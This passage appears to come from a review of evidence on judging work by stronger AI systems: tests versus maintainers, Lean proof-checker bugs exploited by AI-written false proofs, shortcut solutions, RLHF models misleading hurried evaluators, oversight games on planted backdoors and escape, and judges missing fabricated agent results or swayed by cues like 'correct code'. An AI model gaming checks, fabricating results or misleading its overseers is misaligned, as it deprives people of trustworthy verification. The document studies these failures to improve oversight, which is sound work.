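Tests can also miss what an experienced person would notice. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and said whether they would accept them. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. Most of the problems were short, and the original human solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

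The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the AI results so that 68% counted as a perfect score. Even then, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

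Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because its style was poor, meaning it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A change rejected only for its style might still have solved the problem, if the problem was to fix the bug rather than to write code the project would keep.

Fussy maintainers probably don't explain most of the gap, though. METR tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the AI scores were still about half as high as on the tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so current agents may do better.

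Tests can also reject correct solutions. When METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found valid changes for one of 27 issues. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions. Adding more tests of this kind may reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. Checking relations between outputs is less likely to cause false rejections, provided that every correct solution has to satisfy those relations.

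The maintainers know their projects well and could probably have written the fixes themselves. A weaker overseer would often have only the test results, and a pass by these models was much weaker evidence that the problem was solved than it looked.

### When the proof checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026, the formal-methods researcher Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, containing a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The alleged proof of the conjecture a year earlier had produced 32 errors when people ran it, but Lean accepted Kumar's file. The disproof was still invalid, because it exploited a bug in the part of Lean that does the final check on proofs.

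Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers say they published a fix within an hour, and skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes their account. Gopinathan's reduction is a good example of checking whether an argument proves too much. The same bug could also have produced a proof that the Collatz conjecture was true.

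The usual safeguard is to run the proof through a second checker. Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug, but that version had an unrelated one, which its developers had only just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A notice from Lean (2026) urged people who might receive malicious proofs to update both checkers.

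Developers fixed more bugs in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found one of them with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two false proofs that exploited it. The release notes from Lean (2026) make it possible to compare how the checkers did:

| False proof | Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz "disproof", July | Accepted | Accepted by a week-old version | Affected by the same bug |
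| One false proof, August | Accepted | Accepted | Believed to be unaffected |
| Two false proofs by an OpenAI agent, August | Accepted | Rejected | Not reported |

Lean4lean, another checker, was vulnerable in July because its developers had adapted the relevant part from Lean. A second checker is useful only if it fails on different proofs from the first. According to presentation slides from Lean (2026), which list several independent checkers, disagreements between checkers expose bugs that a single checker would miss.

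Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. This is a reasonable estimate for honest mistakes, but not for a solver looking for a proof that both will accept. Checking the proof in a completely different system, as Ramos and colleagues did for the Jacobian counterexample in Isabelle, is safer still, but somebody then has to write the proof again.

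Shortness can help overseers catch a bad proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean apparently accepting a tiny proof of a theorem whose real proof is enormous, so its length alone revealed the problem. Two formal-methods specialists have since bet $256 on whether an AI-written Lean proof will mislead experienced users for at least 48 hours within a year. The one betting against it argues that a small package would be easy to audit, although a large one might not be.

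### A right answer by the wrong method

An answer can match the intended statement, pass good tests and satisfy a working checker, and still not show what the overseer wanted to know. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, study this in mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with known answers. They define "solution hacking" as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a way of using the ability the problem is meant to test. They decide whether a solution qualifies by asking three questions:

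- Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem was meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- Does it bypass the ability in question, or is it merely a different way of using it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess fits some of the conditions?

Testing a candidate answer can therefore be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. The answer was right, but the model hadn't calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had no grounds for excluding them. In a different problem, a model also tried out a candidate metal, but only after deriving an equation that any answer had to satisfy and that ruled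 out the other candidates. Ren and colleagues count that solution as legitimate.

In Ren and colleagues' main example from mathematics, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. The researchers call this a shortcut because the model used a local search instead of the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

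### How common are shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues had a panel of three judge models examine solutions by 11 models. The panel flagged as shortcuts 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. When the answer to a competition or exam problem matched the reference answer, the panel still flagged between 8.2% of solutions (for Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (for GPT-4.1). Counting only the strongest version in each family of models, the first three rates become 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

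To see how far to trust the panel, Ren and colleagues asked experts with PhDs to label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and it decided by majority vote. No model judged its own work, so in those cases the other two had to agree before flagging a solution. The panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. The published error counts cover 293 solutions:

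| | Experts: legitimate | Experts: shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Panel did not flag it | 158 | 40 |
| Panel flagged it | 32 | 63 |

The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts (40 of 103) and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions (32 of 190). A legitimate solution was therefore about 2.1 times as likely as a shortcut to go unflagged. If an overseer initially thinks a solution has a 50% chance of being legitimate, an unflagged verdict raises this to about 68%. A flag is stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a shortcut by about 3.6.

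Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel's missed shortcuts outnumbered its false flags. This holds for the experts' sample, where 35% of solutions were shortcuts, but it may not hold where shortcuts are rarer. If there were no shortcuts, a panel that wrongly flags 17% of legitimate solutions would report a rate of 17%, slightly above the 16.1% reported for the strongest models on competition problems. However, the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, so it must make fewer false flags there, and the experts' sample deliberately included extra suspicious solutions. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the reported ones, and the increase with difficulty is more believable than any single figure.

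The judges had the most trouble when catching a shortcut would have meant redoing the work. In one case, a solver claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and an earlier single-model version of the judge accepted the claim. The expert found that the number was 23² × 1,867, so dividing by 23 would have shown that it wasn't prime. The panel caught 76% of shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where Ren and colleagues think the judge models are close to the limit of their ability. Adding a weaker model as a third judge for solutions written by a panel member reduced overall agreement with the experts from 75.4% to 72.7%.

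### Every step can be correct

Ren and colleagues tested whether a model could catch shortcuts by checking solutions line by line, looking only for incorrect steps. They used 109 shortcuts and 117 legitimate solutions, all with correct answers. The model flagged 53% of the legitimate solutions for small slips and found nothing wrong with 15% of the shortcuts. They also report that only about 42% of the flagged solutions were shortcuts, but the other rates imply about 60%. With either figure, a flag from this check is a poor indicator of whether a solution is a shortcut.

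A short answer can pass a check without solving the problem because it can leave out a necessary step without containing an incorrect one. The thallium calculation was accurate, but the model never made a comparison that the argument needed. A better check is to ask what else would fit the evidence and have the solver rule it out. For thallium, this takes two short calculations and turns the shortcut into a sound argument.

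Ren and colleagues also tried telling models not to take shortcuts. They tested four sets of instructions on the three panel models, and each set let a model decline if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The table compares the usual instructions with the mildest and strictest of the four sets on hard problems. The mildest set explained how the graders would give credit and allowed systematic search where that was the intended method. The strictest required the model to commit to a method in advance and label each key step as derived or guessed.

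| Instructions | Correct | Flagged as shortcuts | Correct and unflagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Mildest | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Forbidding shortcuts mostly produced refusals rather than more correct, unflagged solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the original score came from shortcuts, since models that could solve these problems properly should have done so when shortcuts were forbidden. On competition mathematics, though, one set of instructions raised the share of correct, unflagged solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%.

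The strictest instructions also lowered the share of correct answers by 8.2 percentage points, and 3.4 of those points came from solutions that the panel considered legitimate. The mildest instructions look like the better choice because they nearly halved the flagged solutions with almost no such loss. But the panel misses many shortcuts, and the judge's and solvers' instructions draw on the same expert labels, so some of the improvement might come from models presenting their shortcuts more convincingly.

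### Does the method matter if the answer is right?

Someone who needs only the answer may have no reason to object to a search. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so in the six-primes problem, finding six primes that multiply to the given number establishes the answer conclusively, as Ren and colleagues' third question requires. By their own test, then, their best-known example does not seem to be a shortcut, unless the problem required a particular method. The thallium solution is a much better example, because the model's check left other answers open.

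Their figures also show that a flag is an unreliable guide to whether the answer is right. These percentages follow from their results on the hard problems with the usual instructions:

| Solver | Correct when flagged | Correct when unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 50% |

A flagged solution was much less likely to be right if it came from GPT-5.2, but slightly more likely if it came from Claude Opus 4.7. An overseer who rejected every flagged solution from Claude Opus 4.7 would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

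The method matters more when the overseer wants to predict how the solver will do on other problems, as a developer does when testing a model before release, or when the overseer can't confirm the answer any other way. Ren and colleagues had an answer key, but someone identifying an unknown salt would not, and would have to rely on the solver having ruled out the alternatives. An overseer who only wants the six primes can check them by multiplying them together, but one who wants to know whether the model can factorise large numbers should give it a product of primes of very different sizes, where searching near the sixth root will find nothing.

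## How well do people judge work by systems that outperform them?

On 10 March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoid this because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. The English-language commentators, one of them a professional of the highest rank, found the move strange, and one said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, called it beautiful and said he had never seen a human play such a move.

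AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the move exceptionally strong and use it as their main example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

Move 37 didn't fit the patterns that strong players had learned to recognise, so at first, like novices, they could only say that it looked wrong.

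AlphaGo's win is only weak evidence that the move was good, because a game of Go has around 200 moves and a strong player can win despite a poor one. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 80% of the time if the move was good and 75% if it was a mild mistake. Someone who gave the move a 50% chance of being good should raise that to about 52% after the win. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about a thousand games from that position with the move and another thousand without it.

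### Can experts learn a stronger player's ideas?

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people what AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any human, had learned by playing against itself.

The researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it rated lower, and searched its neural network for a simple pattern of activity that was stronger in the chosen line. They called each pattern a concept.

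Most of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because these could be reconstructed at least as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

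Four top grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of puzzles, studied its solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

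In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The extra move drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king, though it looks like a wasted move. That weakness allowed White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later, which would otherwise have lost the game.

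An overseer who saw only the first two bishop moves would have had good reason to object to them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it, which is close to a false rejection.

The improvement is encouraging but could have several causes. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves, although the researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the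 time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, but they describe the study only as a proof of concept.

AlphaZero's move always counted as the right answer, which is a bigger problem for training overseers than the sample size. The grandmasters got better at predicting a stronger player, but that doesn't show they got better at noticing when that player is wrong. An overseer who has learned to judge solutions as a system does might approve its mistakes more readily. A better test would mix AlphaZero's surprising moves with equally surprising bad ones and ask the grandmasters to sort them.

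### More approval, but no more right answers

The best-known experiment on people being misled by a model's answers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is now mostly of historical interest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this makes the answers better or only more convincing.

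In one task, the model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training.

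Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with evaluations of answers to the same kind of question and once with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. In all three experiments, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

| | False acceptances before | False acceptances after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
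|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific training | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general training | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. When the model had received the task-specific training, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

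The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The evaluator approved the trained model's program and rejected the untrained model's, which failed the first test they tried.

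This happened partly because of the training setup. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the set, as a stand-in for human approval. The model learned to write programs that pass simple tests, much like the one that returns 5050 in the sum example. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model gave more right answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

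The evaluators were also weaker overseers mainly because they had little time. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The dataset's correct answers were established by asking several people who had no time limit, so evaluators with more time might well have found them too. The models were small even for 2024. The experiment shows that training can exploit hurried checking, but it doesn't measure how often a careful person would accept a wrong answer from a much more capable system.

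It is also poor evidence about simple answers, because the trained model's wrong programs were more complicated than the untrained model's, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore gave up reading them and relied on tests.

### Specialists and AI proofs

More recent evidence comes from research mathematics, where the systems were much stronger and the evaluators had more time. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions from their own research without publishing the answers, and invited people to try them with AI. They had planned no formal grading, but according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they soon found that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

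Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia. OpenAI had people choose the best of a few attempts on some problems, so these results didn't come from the systems alone.

The organisers ran the second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished problems, each of which had a human proof of at most eight pages. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 proofs the systems returned, with two or three referees for each proof, and weren't told which system had written it.

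A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Mathematicians disagree about how many gaps a proof may contain, so the organisers told the referees to call a gap minor only if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

| Editors' decision | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
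| Major revisions | 3 |
| Rejected | 19 |

The systems therefore passed 17 times out of 39, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems.

The disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe were mostly about how good or bad a proof was, not whether it should pass. For one proof about computability, one referee recommended minor revisions and the other thought it essentially flawless. For a proof about matroids (abstract structures that generalise linear independence), the referees argued over whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a "fact" that was supposedly in the literature but wasn't. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time on ideas for proving it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers did fall close to the line between passing and failing, which left the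 final scores slightly uncertain.

Unlike the Go commentators, the referees could recognise a good idea they hadn't seen before. One problem was to show that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. The people who set it took four to five weeks to prove this. One system found a different proof with a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. A specialist can check a proof step by step, whereas move 37 came without an explanation.

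The referees also distinguished simplicity from quality. In a problem that asked for a way of counting certain objects, they passed one system's answer that they found simpler than the human one but more contrived and less natural. Two systems' proofs of a result about lattices were correct but hard to learn from. One referee said one of them followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

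First Proof's third round, in October 2026, used a similar process with five systems. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and about a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. So specialists can accept a proof as correct even if they find it badly written, but an overseer who needs a clear explanation to follow a proof may not be able to accept it.

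The organisers also began to deduct marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they were unsure. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right, a lower success rate than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a system that sometimes declines is right whenever it does answer.

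### What could a non-specialist have caught?

The referees knew their fields, and in their reports they compared the AI proofs with the human ones. A weaker overseer has neither that expertise nor a human proof for comparison. But many of the 22 failed proofs in the second round had faults that someone without specialist knowledge might have noticed.

According to the editors' summaries, five of the failed proofs included a statement that they were incomplete. Another seven relied at an important point on a source that did not support the claim it was cited for. An overseer could have rejected the first five by reading them carefully, and might have caught some of the other seven by looking up the source.

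The problem that defeated every system is a good illustration. It asks for a proof that certain maps between four-dimensional boxes can exist only if the boxes' side lengths satisfy particular inequalities. All four attempts failed, each in a different way:

- One made real progress but said clearly that it had not proved the main result.
- One proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
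- One quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, credited it to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few trivial steps. The paper contains no such theorem.
- One relied on two false inequalities.

The third attempt is suspiciously simple in the clearest sense, since its argument was easy only because it assumed the result. Anyone with access to the cited paper could have looked for the theorem. Checking the fourth needed only some arithmetic. If you double the side lengths of both boxes, one side of each inequality grows by a factor of 16 and the other by a factor of 32, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size.

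Other mistakes would probably have got past a non-specialist. In the equilibrium problem, another system presented a proof as complete although it misquoted a known result. The result guarantees a property only "almost everywhere", but the step labelled the "key point" of the proof used it as if it held everywhere. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions, as long as a random choice has zero probability of hitting one. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction, even though fractions such as 1/2 lie in that range. All three referees rejected the proof, but Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

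They also noticed that the AI proofs tended to be meticulous on routine parts and cursory on the hardest steps, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". This is especially unhelpful to weaker overseers, because the parts they can check are the ones most likely to be right. An overseer could ask the system to identify and expand the hardest step, then take that step to a specialist.

An overseer who rejected every proof with a citation error would have rejected some correct ones. One accepted proof credited a result to the wrong paper, and another cited a theorem without correctly saying where to find it.

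### When nobody has time to check

Specialists are scarce. In First Proof's second round, 30 referees met for two days to review 39 proofs of at most 12 pages each, or about one and a half days of a specialist's time per proof. In October 2026, according to Liu, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts written by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. At First Proof's rate, refereeing all 722 would take about 1,100 days of specialists' time, and probably more, since many are likely to be harder than First Proof's problems.

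More time may not be enough for people to judge a long proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that the public expects refereeing to establish correctness, but that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026, after working with Claude, was an extreme case. Liu puts the Lean file at about 17 million lines, and it came with only a short explanatory note.

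Nobody could have refereed the proof by reading it, so people checked the theorem's statement instead. Experts had written a definition of the Riemann hypothesis for Lean's mathematical library long before the proof existed, and mathematicians used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in the file was exactly the hypothesis as defined there. The first guides for human readers still left unproved a list of hypotheses needed for the central inequality. So people could accept the result before anyone had written a complete proof that a person could read.

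Most papers don't come with a Lean proof, and some institutions have started to check the authors as well as the work. STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require authors to explain their papers on video because AI has made it easier to write a paper without understanding it.

This is similar to asking a skilled geometry solver to fill in the steps they skipped. An author who doesn't understand the proof may struggle to explain the steps that are rushed in the written version. But viewers can't ask follow-up questions of a video, and an author could rehearse an explanation that a model had written. An author can also understand a proof that is wrong, and mathematicians have given clear talks about proofs that later turned out to contain errors. The rule seems more useful for checking whether anyone understands the work than for finding errors in it.

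### Comparing stronger and weaker evaluators

To learn how much an overseer's ability matters, you would need to give the same AI answers to people with different levels of skill. Wen and colleagues list the lack of such a comparison as a limitation of their study. First Proof used only specialists. In *RMA* (2026), which describes an AI system for research mathematics, mathematicians assessed solutions to First Proof problems only in their own areas of expertise.

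None of these studies varied the length or simplicity of the solutions either. *RMA* told the mathematicians not to base their assessments on length. This is sensible for fair scoring, but it means the results can't show whether short answers mislead people. When the mathematicians disagreed about a first-round solution, *RMA* recorded it as inconclusive, so the reported verdicts don't show how each one judged it.

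First Proof has published most of what a better experiment would need, including the AI proofs, the human proofs and the referees' reports. Researchers could give the 39 second-round proofs to graduate students and undergraduates without the human solutions, and count false acceptances and false rejections separately. They could also prepare shorter and longer versions of each proof and have specialists confirm that the edits hadn't introduced or fixed any errors.

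## How well do weaker models judge stronger ones on their own?

The studies of human evaluators did not compare stronger evaluators with weaker ones. This comparison is easy with language models, because a researcher can have any model judge any other and repeat the trial hundreds of times.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used pairings like this to estimate how well oversight works as the capability gap grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning. Sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger side's odds by ten, so a side 400 points behind wins about one time in 11.

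The paper measures general ability by each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which reflects how often people prefer its replies. The models also played four games against one another, and each model received two ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to get past the overseer.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
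| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%.

Engels and colleagues estimated these rates from fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, rather than observing them directly. They also let the overseer work in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with an 80% chance each give a 64% chance overall. The table uses the number of stages that gives the best result.

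### What a game can show about judging a solution

Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the closest to judging a solution. The attacker has to write a program that passes the original tests, gives a wrong answer on an input the attacker chooses, and doesn't look suspicious to the overseer. Stronger attackers won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, not because their working backdoors were more likely to get past the overseer. Even the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% presumably comes from extrapolating to stronger attackers than Engels and colleagues tested.

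The Wargames figure is even less informative about the gap. A third model narrated the story and decided who had won. Stronger models were hardly any better at escaping than weaker ones, so the overseer's success rate is probably low because the game favours the escaping AI.

In Mafia, debate and Wargames, general ability improved play as the overseer more than play as its opponent. This is encouraging for developers who can strengthen the overseer, though it doesn't help an overseer that has already fallen far behind. The games also assume that the opponent is trying to deceive. Outside them, a short wrong answer may be an honest mistake, and a short right answer has no counterpart in the games at all. We can therefore learn little from these estimates about how often overseers reject correct answers.

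### Sixteen pairs of judges and agents

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, ran a more direct comparison using four Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both judge and agent, and the judge was smaller than the agent in six of the 16 pairs. The judge had to say whether the agent had done its task or invented the results, for example by creating a fake file. For each agent, half of the 400 records were deceptive, so guessing would score 50%.

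Ordinary judge models scored 78–85% when judging the smallest agent and 62–71% when judging the largest, so their margin over guessing fell by roughly half. Smaller judges did worse than larger ones, and asking a judge to reason step by step did not reliably help.

I would not rely too heavily on this decline as a measure of the capability gap's effect, because it also appears with a judge that was far stronger than every agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71% on the smallest Qwen agent and 63% on the largest. Larger agents apparently write more convincing fabrications, which can fool a judge whether or not it is weaker than the agent. Oddly, Opus 4.5 scored below the range for the much smaller Qwen judges on the easiest agent.

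On two other benchmarks, which cover unsafe actions and broken constraints, Opus 4.5's accuracy didn't fall steadily as the Qwen agents got larger. On the broken-constraints benchmark, it was most accurate when judging work by Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much stronger agent. A majority vote of three frontier models determined the correct labels throughout, so "accuracy" means agreement with that majority.

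Elaborate deceptions, such as fabricated evidence or a long chain of false reasoning, left more traces and were easier to catch. Judges had more trouble with plain omissions, such as an agent ignoring a constraint or not reporting an error. This difference matters for short answers because wrong ones often fail by omission, like the program for summing integers that skips odd numbers.

Judges did much better when they only had to answer small factual questions and a logic program combined their answers. Suppose a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total is within budget, but the hotel starts a day early. A judge forming an overall impression can miss this, but a program that compares the two dates will catch it. With this method, judges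 of every size scored above 90% on every Qwen agent. The remaining errors came mostly from misreading the records or turning the user's request into the wrong list of questions.

### Weak solvers can be hard to grade too

Whether a judge finds a weak solver's work easier to grade, as the capability gap alone would predict, depends on whether the judge has the answer. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark AI proofs of competition problems out of 7 and compared the experts' marks with those of several judge models. Some judges also received a reference solution and a marking scheme.

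| Judge | Average error on strong models' proofs | Average error on weak models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3, with solution and scheme | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| o3, alone | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o, with solution and scheme | 2.20 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3.00 | 3.93 |

Only o3 with the reference material graded the weak models' proofs more accurately than the strong models' proofs. About 70% of the weak models' proofs deserved no marks, but GPT-4o tended to give them some anyway. On the strong models' proofs, GPT-4o working alone awarded 2.6 points too many on average, compared with 0.9 for o3. The two columns cover different problems, so small differences between them mean little, but GPT-4o's over-marking is too large to explain that way.

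The reference material nearly eliminated o3's average over-marking, but GPT-4o still gave 1.8 points too many. An answer key helps a weak judge less than one might hope, because the judge still has to work out whether an argument that looks different from the key establishes the same result.

### Padding a program wins approval

Judges that can't tell whether a solution works may be swayed by how it looks. Moon, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), using programs people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. The judges saw the task and the program but no tests. The researchers inserted unused functions, which made the program longer without changing what it did.

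One unused function shifted accuracy by about three percentage points on average, with no consistent direction. On Python programs, GPT-4o became stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. Adding more functions to the Python programs had a clearer effect on Gemini, the only judge that took this part of the test:

| Unused functions | Average length of right programs | Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
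|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 characters | 20.3% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 558 | 18.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 981 | 15.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 10.7% | 53.4% |

The judge was biased against short programs. It was about twice as likely to reject a correct program in its short form as in its longest form, though it was also less likely to accept an incorrect program in its short form. Its approval is weaker evidence that a program is correct when the program is padded. If half the programs are correct, an approved program has about a 69% chance of being correct without padding and 63% with eight unused functions.

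Moon and colleagues can't say whether the judge was responding to length or to apparent complexity, since the padding increased both. They also didn't compare different methods of solving the same problem. A loop that sums the integers from 1 to n differs from the formula n(n+1)/2 in more than length, and a judge that favors padding might still rate the formula higher.

Very small cues also swayed the judges. Writing "correct code" at the top of a wrong Python program raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 36.5% to 48.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 16.5% to 41.9%. Replacing the names in a program with random single letters made Gemini slightly stricter, while longer random names made it more lenient. A terse program full of one-letter names could therefore be penalized for both its length and its names, and adding "correct code" to a short wrong program could offset much of the penalty. All of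 the judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so these effects may well differ in size for current models.

### Dense notation and missing steps

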